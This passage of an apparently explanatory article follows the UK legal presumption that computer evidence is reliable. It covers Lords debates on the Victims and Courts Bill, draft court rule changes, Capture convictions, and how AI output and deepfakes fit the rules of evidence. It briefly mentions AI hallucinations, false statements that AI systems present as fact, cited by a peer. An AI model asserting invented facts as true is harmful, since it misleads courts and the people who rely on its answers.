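The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. Ten months later Levitt told the Lords that the government was still evaluating them. Beamish accused ministers of "hiding behind consultation", and Levitt rejected the charge.

By the March debate she had moved towards changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of passing a new statute. Arbuthnot was willing to give her "the benefit of the doubt". He asked for further meetings, perhaps including the barrister Sam Stein KC, and for the government to look at the rules for civil cases as well. But he warned that her plan "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law as the Victims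 and Courts Act 2026.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that writes the rules, discussed the subject on 1 May. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members noted the "potentially severe consequences" of making somebody prove in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The drafts concern hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, and the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Such changes might make prosecutors more careful but would not abolish the presumption.

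*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), the next set of amendments, came into force on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules. The presumption therefore still applies in criminal cases, more than 25 years after section 69 lapsed.

The Post Office is contesting an appeal over Capture, the branch accounting software that came before Horizon. Beamish told the Lords in March that there were fewer than 30 Capture convictions and that the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The defendant in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

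### From accounting software to AI

The government has said that any reform should take account of AI, and its call for evidence proposed to cover AI output along with other software-generated material. Chakrabarti told the Lords in February that AI, including its ability to produce deepfakes, made the presumption even more dangerous. The law reform charity JUSTICE made the same argument in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In March Kidron also cited hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact, and asked for a more careful review of the presumption after the immediate changes.

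Hallucinations and deepfakes raise different legal problems. A language model that invents a fact may be running exactly as its developers built it, so bringing back section 69, with its requirement to prove that the computer was "operating properly", would do little to help a court decide whether the answer was true. The March amendment would have done more, because its test was whether the evidence itself was reliable. Deepfakes are forged recordings, and the ministry's plan excludes photographs and video. Unless the ministry changes the plan, courts will have to detect deepfakes under the ordinary rules for checking whether an exhibit is genuine.

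Probable Futures proposed to the ministry that courts sort software into three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would look more closely at the output of more complex and opaque systems. This would suit AI better than a single test for all computers, although courts would need experts to place each system in the right tier.

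Arbuthnot himself seems to have said little about AI by name. His committee took AI as one of its case studies, but its report was the collective view of all twelve members. In debates on the data bill, according to Parallel Parliament, he supported a legal defence for ethical hackers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, and asked the House, "What on earth could be wrong with that?" That proposal concerned cybercrime rather than AI.

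Lord Arbuthnot did not speak in the Lords debate of 8 January 2026 on whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable, according to the full record on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the debate, called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, and Lord Clement-Jones wanted binding legislation. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, came closest to Arbuthnot's concerns. She described a recent power cut in Berlin that hit 45,000 households, and pointed out that an AI system for predicting floods would fail without electricity. She also warned that people are tempted to treat any judgement by a computer as infallible, especially one labelled AI.
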